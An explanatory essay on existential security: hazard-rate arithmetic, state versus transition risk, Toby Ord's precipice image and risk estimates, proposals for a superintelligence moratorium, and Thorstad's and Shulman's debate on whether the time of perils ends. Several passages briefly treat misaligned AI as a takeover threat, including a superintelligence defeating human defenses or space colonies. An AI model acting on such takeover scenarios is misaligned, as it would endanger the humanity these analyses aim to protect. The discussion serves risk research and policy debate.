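# Whether existential security comes from restraint or from passing through a dangerous period

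## What is existential security, and why is the way to it disputed?

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of humanity destroying itself, or of permanently losing its future in some other way, is low and stays low. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), but the worry behind it is older. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, some philosophers, scientists and economists have argued that humanity can have a long future only if it permanently reduces the risks it now runs. They disagree about how to do this. Some want to hold back dangerous technology until people can handle it. Others reply that waiting is also risky because the world is already dangerous.

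An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Besides extinction, Ord counts a worldwide collapse of civilization from which nobody ever recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed billions of people and threw the survivors back to subsistence farming would not qualify if their descendants could rebuild. A catastrophe that left everyone alive could qualify, because, as the entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points out, humanity could survive indefinitely and still never fulfil its potential.

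For Ord, existential security means limiting the total risk, not eliminating it. He regards zero risk as an impossible target, and one that people might do harm by chasing. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity long before it had much technology. He compares existential risk to a budget that has to last for the whole future, so each generation can use only a little of it. He recommends bringing this century's risk down to a very low level and then continuing to reduce it.

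### Adding up risk over time

A budget needs a unit of account, and writers on the subject use the hazard rate: the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of survival follows from it. Over a short interval the chance of coming through is one minus the hazard for that interval, and the chance of coming through many intervals in a row is the product of all those numbers. As the intervals shrink, the product becomes an exponential. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t and H is the sum (strictly, the integral) of δ(t) from now on, the probability of survival S is

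S = e^(−H)

The chance of surviving is e (about 2.718) to the power of minus the cumulative risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12 over a year. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is a little under 12% because each month's hazard matters only if the world has survived the months before it. Cumulative risk is therefore not a probability, and it can exceed 1. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

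Ord roughly estimates the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. We can compare a future in which the risk stays at that level every century with one in which it halves every century, to one in twelve, then one in twenty-four, and so on.

| Centuries from now | Chance of surviving if the risk stays at one in six | Chance of surviving if the risk halves every century |
|---|---|---|
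| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 10 | 16% | 70% |
| 100 | about 1 in 80 million | 70% |
| No limit | 0 | 70% |

If the risk stays constant, each century adds 0.18 to the cumulative total, which grows without limit. The total never exceeds about 0.35 if the risk halves each century. About nine tenths of that danger falls in the first three centuries, and almost none remains after ten. The remaining 30% chance of catastrophe comes from the period before the risk has fallen, and later safety cannot reduce it.

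In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) state that long-term survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. Roughly, they add, this means the world must be on track to grow ever safer. However, risk can keep falling forever and still fall too slowly. Suppose it is one in six this century, one in twelve the next, and one in eighteen after that, with the denominator rising by six each century. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is then about 41%, and of surviving a million centuries about 9%. The chance keeps falling toward zero because the sum of the risks has no upper limit.

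A risk that is "low and stays low" is therefore enough only if it is very low or the future has an end. By Ord's figures, a steady risk of 1% per century would give humanity only another hundred centuries on average, compared with the roughly two thousand it has already lived through. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value each century, he puts the chance of never suffering a catastrophe at better than 90%. A constant risk could also be good enough over a finite future. For instance, a risk of one in ten billion per year would leave a 95% chance of surviving 500 million years.

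"Survival" in these calculations usually means avoiding a catastrophe caused by humans. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set natural risks aside because they are small, citing an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year. That is reasonable for the next few centuries. But over hundreds of millions of years, even a natural risk of that size would make extinction nearly certain unless people learned to fend it off. This is one reason few people in this debate think humanity can do without advanced technology.

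### State risk and transition risk

So far the hazard rate has been a single number, but whether haste raises or lowers the total risk depends on where the hazard comes from. Most writers rely on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, and transition risk, which comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology. Bostrom calls the second kind step risk. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum entry, credits him with the distinction but notes that scattered mentions of it predate the book.

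A nuclear standoff is a state risk. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its captain, thinking that war might have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, as Ord tells the story, those two consents would have been enough. B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Nothing about that day was a step into the unknown. It was one bad day in a condition that had already lasted for years and that could produce another such day at any time. (Whether a nuclear war would amount to an existential catastrophe is a separate question. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who comes up again below, thought it probably would not.)

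It makes sense to hurry when facing a risk of this kind. If a standoff carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, ending it after fifty years instead of a hundred would cut the total chance from about 18% to under 10%. Bostrom added that speed helps only if people have a realistic prospect of reaching a later period in which the remaining risks are much smaller.

The first use of an untested technology is a transition risk. If a new device has a one in a hundred chance of destroying everything when it is first switched on, switching it on this year rather than next does not by itself change those odds. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk. Delay helps if people use the time to study the device and find the fault, and it hurts if the people who understand the device retire in the meantime. Transition risk therefore gives no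 general reason to go faster or slower, because the danger depends on how well prepared people are when they first use the technology.

A single technology can carry both kinds of risk. Gan models a company building ever more capable AI. State risk is the danger of having a given model in use, and it accrues month by month. Transition risk is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk from existing models continues. The case for slowing down in Gan's model therefore rests on safety research, because what researchers learn in the extra time lowers the hazard of every later model. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much they would learn per month.

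The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk must come from transitions, because man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. That seems too quick, since a technology can pose a transition risk when it arrives and a state risk for as long as it remains. The nuclear standoff is a man-made state risk, and so is any lasting situation in which many people have the means to make a deadly pathogen.

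### The idea of a uniquely dangerous period

The belief that the present is an unusually dangerous period that will pass developed over about four decades. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) collects its main statements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present the "hinge of history" and wrote that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. Parfit mostly asserted this in passing. The only argument MacAskill finds is from a 2015 talk, in which Parfit said that the danger would ease once people had settled other worlds.

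The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) observed that a species on Earth had for the first time become able to wipe itself out, and that the same technology had made it able to travel to other planets. Both abilities appeared within the same few centuries of Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Sagan imagined the same thing happening on many planets. Some civilizations perish, while others "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass through the danger unharmed. Both sides of the present dispute could cite this passage, because the survivors set limits and also pass through the danger, and Sagan did not say which of the two saves them.

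Ord turned these remarks into a book-length case. He argues that humanity's power has grown very fast while its wisdom has grown only falteringly, and that this widening gap cannot last. Over the next few centuries, humanity will either protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. He dates the start of this period to the atomic bomb. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is unusually high now and will be lastingly low afterwards if humanity gets through. The second claim is much harder to support, and some philosophers doubt it. But MacAskill notes that if risk stayed high indefinitely, humanity could not expect a very long future in any case, and much of the reason for treating today's risk as so important would disappear.

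### Two views and three choices

The restraint view is that safety comes from slowing, limiting or forgoing dangerous technology. Its supporters see the main danger in new powers that arrive before anyone knows how to control them. A current example is the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for governments to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without risks such as human extinction, while people keep the use of today's safe applications. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual domain.)

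Supporters of the passage view think safety comes from moving through the dangerous stage without lingering. They think much of the danger comes from conditions that already exist, and they expect later technology and greater wealth to bring protection. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to studies that treat technological stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, though growth could still be too fast.

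People who argue about "slowing down" may mean any of three choices, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

The choice of how fast to go affects when technologies arrive but not their order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyze acceleration in this sense in their basic model. They warn that the result covers only a perfectly balanced change, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together.

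A government could try to change the order in which technologies are developed without taking a view on whether science as a whole should speed up. For example, it could fund vaccine research and discourage work that makes pathogens easier to engineer. Bostrom named this policy differential technological development, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may well do more against pandemics than any change in the overall pace.

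Whether to stop is a separate question, because a permanent halt changes which technologies ever exist. Under state risk, a halt is fatal in the long run. A world frozen at a risk of one in a thousand per century would have an even chance of lasting about 700 centuries, but no chance of lasting forever. Under transition risk, a halt can be the only way to avoid disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing technology resembles Russian roulette, with a fixed chance of disaster at each pull of the trigger. In this model, stopping lowers the chance of eventually being shot, but changing the pace does not.

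These distinctions narrow the dispute somewhat. Scher and his co-authors want to pause one line of technology and leave the rest alone, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result concerns the pace of everything at once. A government could therefore, in principle, sign the agreement and subsidize the rest of science without contradicting either position. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous the world would be during the halt and whether anyone would be better prepared at the end of it.

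## What does Ord's cliff-edge image say about how fast to move?

The title of *The Precipice* comes from an image near the end of its first chapter. Ord describes human history as a journey through wilderness, with wrong turns, hard times and sudden good views. After the travelers cross a mountain pass in the mid-twentieth century, the only way forward is a narrow track along a cliff, which Ord calls "a crumbling ledge". If they fall, they lose everything, and they do not know how likely a fall is. Readers can take different advice about pace from this image, depending on which word they stress.

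### The argument behind the picture

Ord uses the cliff-edge image to sum up his argument about the size of the danger. He guesses that humanity had about a one in a hundred chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and expects it to rise every century if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. He estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about one in 10,000 per century.

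The estimate of natural risk rests on a long record, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been one in a hundred per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Man-made risks have no such record, and Ord describes his estimates for them as rough guesses, open to revision. The table gives his main estimates, as reported in a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and in the paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

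| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with human flourishing | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |

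If these dangers are independent, they combine to a risk of about 18%, close to his overall estimate of one in six. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 10 to 50% chance of escalating into nuclear war with the Soviet Union. His estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is much lower because he considers it far from certain that such a war would end humanity or civilization.

Ord's conclusion that the dangerous period can last only a few centuries depends heavily on his risk estimate of one in six. According to the review, there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and a more skeptical method might give one in 1,000. Humanity could then expect to last about a thousand centuries at the present level of danger, so the dangerous period would not have to end soon.

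### A ledge that is both crumbling and narrow

The ledge in Ord's image is both crumbling and narrow. Because it is crumbling, every minute on it carries some chance that the rock will give way, however carefully the travelers stand. This corresponds to state risk and is a reason to move quickly. Because the ledge is also narrow, each step is dangerous, and a hurried step is more likely to miss. This corresponds to transition risk and is a reason to slow down. The right pace depends on how bad each fault is.

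A small calculation makes this exact. Suppose the ledge is 100 meters long and the hazard of its giving way is 0.001 per minute. Suppose also that the hazard of slipping, on each meter, is 0.00001 times the walking speed v in meters per minute. The crossing takes 100/v minutes, so the cumulative risk H is

H = 0.1/v + 0.001v

The best speed is 10 meters per minute, at which each kind of danger contributes 0.01 and H is 0.02. Walking at half or twice that speed raises H to 0.025. If the rock crumbled four times as fast, the best speed would double. A rope that cut the slipping hazard to a quarter would also double the best speed, and it would halve H. Better preparation can therefore justify a faster crossing, even when preparing delays the start.

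Ord does not separate the risk of moving along the ledge from the risk of staying on it, but his estimates give some idea of each. Nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage were already present when he wrote, and they contribute only about 0.3 percentage points of the total risk. Most of the rest comes from technologies that were still being developed or had not yet been imagined. This division is rough, because the ability to engineer a pandemic would remain dangerous for as long as many people had it. Even so, much more of the risk seems to come from moving along a narrow ledge than from standing on a crumbling one.

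The cliff-edge image also makes lingering look worse than Ord's argument does. Rock on a cliff crumbles whether or not anyone walks on it, but Ord expects the risk to increase "with each century that technological progress continues" unless people make serious efforts to protect themselves. Much of the growing danger therefore comes from continued progress, which the image depicts as walking on.

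People can also slow the crumbling without moving further along the path. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, partly because of progress in controlling emissions, while the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Diplomacy and energy policy changed those risks, and neither required rushing to a later stage of technology. In an interview about *The Precipice* with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord estimated that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

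### Can anyone pull back?

In the same opening chapters, Ord writes that humanity can "pull back from the precipice", and that man-made risks determine how long it has left to "pull back from the brink". These phrases suggest a retreat, which is hard to reconcile with a ledge that is the only way forward. When Fitch asked him which dangers call for speed and which for care, Ord did not say. He returned to the image of the ledge, saying he thinks of the precipice "not as a cliff that one can and should pull back from" but as a uniquely dangerous stretch of humanity's journey.

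The two ways of speaking are compatible if "pulling back" means lowering the risk rather than giving up technology, which is probably what Ord intends. In the book, humanity's alternative to self-destruction is to bring the risk down to a sustainable level, and he never equates this with returning to the technology of an earlier age.

### Many walkers and more than one route

Ord's travelers move together at one speed. Real governments and companies move separately, and a catastrophe caused by one could bring down all the others. A company that slows down may only let a less careful rival pass. The right pace therefore depends partly on whether governments and companies can agree, which an image of a single group can't tell us.

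People may also be able to choose their route along the cliff edge, because technologies can arrive in different orders. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's figures to examine whether superintelligence should come sooner or later. In its estimate, engineered pandemics and the other large man-made dangers add up to a risk of about 8%, not far below the 10% from AI. A superintelligence whose goals matched human interests would probably help people survive those other dangers, which is a reason to want it early, but an early arrival would leave less time to get its goals right. According to the paper, people could also change the order without bringing AI forward, by slowing other dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones (differential technological development).

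The cliff-edge image fits Ord's thinking least well at the end of the path. Travelers on a ledge become safe by reaching firm ground, so every step forward brings them closer to safety. In chapter 7 of the book, Ord describes safety as something people have to build. More advanced technology does not bring them closer to it unless they also develop the institutions and habits to control that technology.

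### Ord's plan for humanity

*What is existential security?*, a post on the EA Forum, collects the main passages of that chapter. Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then spend a long time deciding what kind of future it wants, and only then set about achieving its full potential.

The first phase has two parts, which people can work on at the same time. Ord calls one preserving humanity's potential, which means dealing with the most pressing dangers so that humanity does not fail within the next few decades. The other is protecting that potential through lasting changes to norms and institutions. He compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks people do not have to foresee every future danger if they take each new one seriously from the start, either managing it or "sidestepping"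 it entirely. Sidestepping a danger could include deciding not to build something.

Ord gave Fitch some examples of what this might involve. Governments could appoint ombudspersons to represent future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the British House of Lords. A more mature humanity would devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as it now devotes to developing them. But Ord also noted that people usually learn to manage a technology from accidents, and nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Institutions that must never fail may become too protective, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

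Ord calls the second phase the long reflection. Once the danger was low and would stay low, people could spend centuries on questions such as how to govern many settled planets, or how far to alter human bodies and minds. Some would take part in this public conversation while others got on with their lives. Ord doesn't want to rush this phase, because a wrong answer could also squander humanity's potential.

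Ord considers the expansion of the universe as a reason to rush, since every year entire galaxies move permanently beyond humanity's reach. But he rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the loss is only about one part in five billion per year. Over a century, the loss would be one part in fifty million of what humanity might reach. If waiting that long lowered existential risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would be 500 times the loss. This calculation leaves out what people alive today would lose by waiting and any danger that builds up in the meantime.

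Ord writes that everything after the first phase "can wait". The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* disagrees, arguing that people need to answer some philosophical questions to get through the dangerous period. For example, some philosophers hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. On their view, a peaceful extinction might even be welcome, whereas a permanent dystopia would be terrible. The reviewer suspects that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks, so whether these philosophers are right affects which dangers deserve the most effort now. Ord argues in the book that people unsure about such questions should keep their options open by avoiding extinction. The reviewer answers that survival can also close off options if it leads to a terrible future with no escape.

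### Giving up technology, and slowing it down

Ord writes in the first chapter that he is not "arguing against technology," because without it humanity would eventually succumb to natural disasters and would never reach the best lives it is capable of. He sees the problem more as a lack of wisdom than an excess of technology.

Both are reasons not to give up technology for good, but they are weak reasons not to slow it down. At a natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, a world without protection from asteroids and volcanoes would last a million years on average, so a fifty-year delay would add very little natural risk. If humanity lacks wisdom, a slower pace could help, provided people used the extra time to acquire it. In his later paper *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord suggests putting more effort into some kinds of progress than others, unless people can learn whether faster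 progress overall would also hasten humanity's end.

Ord has since gone further on AI, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on July 2, 2026. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because people expect development to resume automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He does not yet know what limit it should set. Governments might cap what AI systems can do, limit how fast their abilities grow each year, or restrict the computing power companies use to automate AI research.

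In terms of Ord's image, letting AI systems take over much of AI research could mean running along the narrowest part of the ledge. He warns that the systems' abilities may then improve faster than the methods for controlling them, leaving people less prepared for each level of ability than they would otherwise have been. Squeezing five years' progress into one could also skip the smaller accidents from which people usually learn.

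Ord also thinks that, however good safety research becomes, Silicon Valley has no right to decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. He says building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He does not think the United States should race to build it first and then disarm its rivals. He argues that if China saw the United States approaching a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong incentive to strike before the technology was ready. He believes the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, especially once existing systems make the danger clear.

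Ord concedes that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, or leave many companies just below the limit with growing stocks of computing power, ready to race when the moratorium ended. But it might also become normal over time and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain. He is not certain that a moratorium is needed immediately. He told Wiblin in the same conversation that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

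### What each camp can take from Ord

Most of Ord's practical advice favors restraint, including his stress on prudence and lasting norms, the long reflection, his view that little is lost by delay, and now the moratorium. But he does not support a permanent end to technological progress, which he thinks would forfeit humanity's potential.

Ord's diagnosis gives some support to the view that security comes from passing through a dangerous period. He thinks the present level of danger is unsustainable and that humanity cannot return to safety by giving up what it knows. He also insists that people act now, but he wants them to build safeguards, and he does not treat getting powerful technology sooner as a goal in itself.

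One objection to a moratorium on superintelligence is that the other dangers would continue during it. If Ord's estimates are spread evenly over the century, all the dangers in the table apart from AI come to about 0.9% per decade. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove all of them as soon as it arrived, a ten-year moratorium would offset this risk by lowering the risk from AI from 10% to about 9%.

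## Will the danger ever end?

The last calculation assumed, for the sake of argument, that a safe superintelligence would remove every other danger as soon as it arrived. The passage view depends on a similar assumption because, as Bostrom noted, speed helps only if a much safer period is within reach.

Most supporters of restraint also need the dangerous period to end. Suppose a government halts work on superintelligence until researchers know more, and the work then goes well, but some other technology continues to threaten humanity just as badly every century. The halt will have gained humanity some time but little else. People who would give up a technology permanently rely instead on the world staying safe without it.

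### What one safer century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad worked out how much depends on whether the danger will end, using a model he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He revised the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues against the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty, but the algebra applies equally to haste and restraint.

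In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value v and every century carries the same risk r. Any catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At Ord's one in six, the whole future is worth five centuries.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it brings this century's value, v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

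fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to save the world, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter on average. Halving the risk for a century is worth half a century whether the risk was one in six or one in 600, and removing it for a century is worth one century.

Thorstad tried several ways of escaping this result. Measuring the cut in percentage points makes matters worse, because taking a tenth of a point off a risk of 20% is worth only a hundredth as much as taking it off a risk of 0.2%. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps a little. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in a risk of 20% is worth 4.5 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Even permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 18% per century adds only slightly more than half a century to humanity's expected future.

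### A danger that ends

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and q in every century after that. The same cut in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it never exceeds fv. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. It equals the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of a safe future. The table shows the results, in centuries of value, for a 10% cut in a risk of one in six.

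| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.4 | 14 | 139 | 13,900 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 3 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5 | 520 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |

A high value requires a short peril and a very low risk afterwards. Length matters so much because few worlds survive a long peril: at one in six per century, the chance of lasting twenty centuries is under 3%. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens, and might do better to enjoy the time left. (Thorstad's own table uses a risk of 20% and gives similar results.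 The text of both papers attributes a value of 160 centuries to a later risk of one in 1,000, but by the formula it belongs to one in 10,000.)

Muñoz Morán (2023), in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, rebuilt the model in years for the research organization Rethink Priorities so that it could be used to study policies whose effects last only a few years. In one worked example, the risk is about one in five over the first century and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world's present value. Cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth for five years is worth about three days in the report's standard time-of-perils scenario and about four and a half hours if the risk never falls.

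The report also considers a future with several dangerous periods, which it calls great filters. After AI, these might include the death of the sun or hostile aliens. In the report's results, a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk today by only about a fifth, although its summary says about a quarter. One more filter therefore does little to weaken the case that humanity would be safe after getting through a dangerous period, but an endless series would defeat it. Even ten filters, each with a one in five chance of extinction, would leave humanity an 11% chance of survival.

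A commenter on the shorter version that Rethink Priorities published on the EA Forum objected to the model's standard setting for later risk, 0.01% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about one in 10^43, so the model rules out a long future by assumption. Muñoz Morán agreed that readers should not anchor on 0.01% and that a much smaller number might be more realistic, but had no strong intuition either way. The setting amounts to 1% per century, the leftmost column of the table above.

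The same commenter pointed out that survival is evidence of safety. If people know only that the risk of extinction per century is constant, and consider every level from zero to one equally likely, they should put the chance of extinction in the first century at one half. If they survive, they should put it at one third for the second century, then one quarter for the third, and so on. Their estimate falls even though the actual risk stays the same, because each century they survive makes the higher levels of risk less likely.

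### Other planets

People who think present risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad notes that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Getting from one in six to one in 10,000 means dividing the risk by more than 1,600, and anyone who expects such a drop needs a specific reason.

Sagan expected space travel to end the danger, because a disaster on one planet would not wipe out a civilization living on many. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from AI and engineered pandemics. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a small colony on Mars, and people able to spread a deadly pathogen across the Earth might also get it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a danger reached them, but Thorstad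 thinks humanity is many millennia away from building them. The perilous period would then last at least as long as the ones near the bottom of the table.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that not every settlement has to survive. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology can travel as a signal, but it can only harm settlements that receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off communication, perhaps using their own superintelligence to keep it cut off. If even a minority of these settlements survived, humanity could still have a very long future.

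Readers of the post objected that an AI that wanted the settlers dead could send a probe instead of a signal, and that even present spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. They added that settlers on a hostile planet would need advanced technology just to breathe, and might depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. The post's author replied that few attackers would have a motive to hunt down isolated settlers, and that defenders would have an advantage at such distances. That may be right about independent settlements, but nobody has built one yet. Space settlement seems more likely to prolong a safe period than to create one within a few centuries.

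### Growing wisdom

Ord thinks the danger will end when humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. He compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence and patience. He means virtues of humanity as a whole, which could become more patient through better institutions even if individual people did not.

Thorstad objects that Ord does not explain why such virtues should grow quickly, or how they would reduce the risk by so much. He first considers unity. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to count only 5% of the harm that an existential catastrophe would do to the living. A united humanity would count all of it, so its reason to act would be at most twenty times as strong. If the risk fell in proportion, it would go from one in six to one in 120 per century, which is still far too high to make a long future likely. As for patience, Thorstad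 doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity is less damaging than it looks, because the risk need not fall in proportion to the motive for reducing it. Unity would also remove some dangers directly, since a united humanity would have no great-power wars or arms races. But by the estimate Ord gave Fitch, ending great-power wars would remove only about a tenth of the risk, so that would not be enough either.

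Ord could also reply that he is proposing a goal, and that people can work toward wisdom without being able to predict it. That is a fair defense of his plan. It does not help anyone who wants to justify a risk taken today by the safety that wisdom will bring later. (Thorstad also discusses rising wealth as a reason for risk to fall, which the next section takes up.)

### Protective technology and stable institutions

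*The discount rate is not zero*, another EA Forum post, argues that risk will never fall to a very low level because old threats linger after people have learned to manage them, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. The post estimates that humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years.

In a comment on it, the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven reasons to expect the opposite within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long. Wealth and technology would protect people from every natural disaster. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization, installed everywhere, would stop pathogens. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Local factories would make most goods, so supply chains would be short and could recover from disruption. Settlements in space would add protection against local disasters. AI systems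 with good goals would block those with bad ones. Advanced technology would also make policies stable, because the same AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Several of these would work whatever the source of the threat. A building that filters and sterilizes its air protects its occupants from both natural and engineered viruses, including ones not yet designed. This partly answers the worry about new threats. But protective technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, which Ord himself is wary of developing, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it.

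Shulman's point about stability is the most general of the seven. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a condition that can last, and then to stay there. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could stand, or leave successors, for millions of years. Shulman answers that institutions run by AI could last far longer than those run by people. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly lists a permanent world government among the arrangements that could become fixed after the arrival of AI as capable as people. However, extinction and an inescapable dystopia would also last, so Shulman's argument gives a reason to think the danger will end, but not that it will end well.

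Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, and argues that his opponents need to be more than 99% sure that it will not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is one in six per century forever and a 50% chance that it is one in 10,000. After a hundred centuries the chance of survival is still about 49.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the safe possibility, since the dangerous one adds very little after the first twenty centuries or so. Shulman takes this point from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, they should discount the distant future at the lowest plausible rate.

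How sure the opponents need to be depends on how low the risk would fall after the dangerous period. Suppose someone sees only a 1% chance that the danger will end after two centuries, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at one in six per century. If the later risk would be one in 10,000 per century, the 10% cut is worth about 1.5 centuries to that person. If it would be one in a million, the cut is worth 139 centuries, the same as if the person were certain that the risk would fall to one in 10,000. A small chance of extreme safety can therefore account for most of the cut's estimated value. Some people see this as a strength of the argument, and others as a reason to distrust it.

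### Aligned superintelligence

Many people who worry about AI expect an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals match human interests, to end the dangerous period. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions to address in a single paper.

That is a large omission, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* says that it puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates, and people who accept those estimates already believe that AI could become powerful enough to overcome every human defense. They therefore have some reason to think that an equally powerful AI with good goals could defend humanity against nearly everything else. Thorstad's papers show that the case for safety after the dangerous period is weak when it doesn't rely on AI. In 2022 he called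 the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and in 2023 he said only that it was not well supported. The milder wording suits his argument better, because the argument leaves out his opponents' main reason for accepting the hypothesis.

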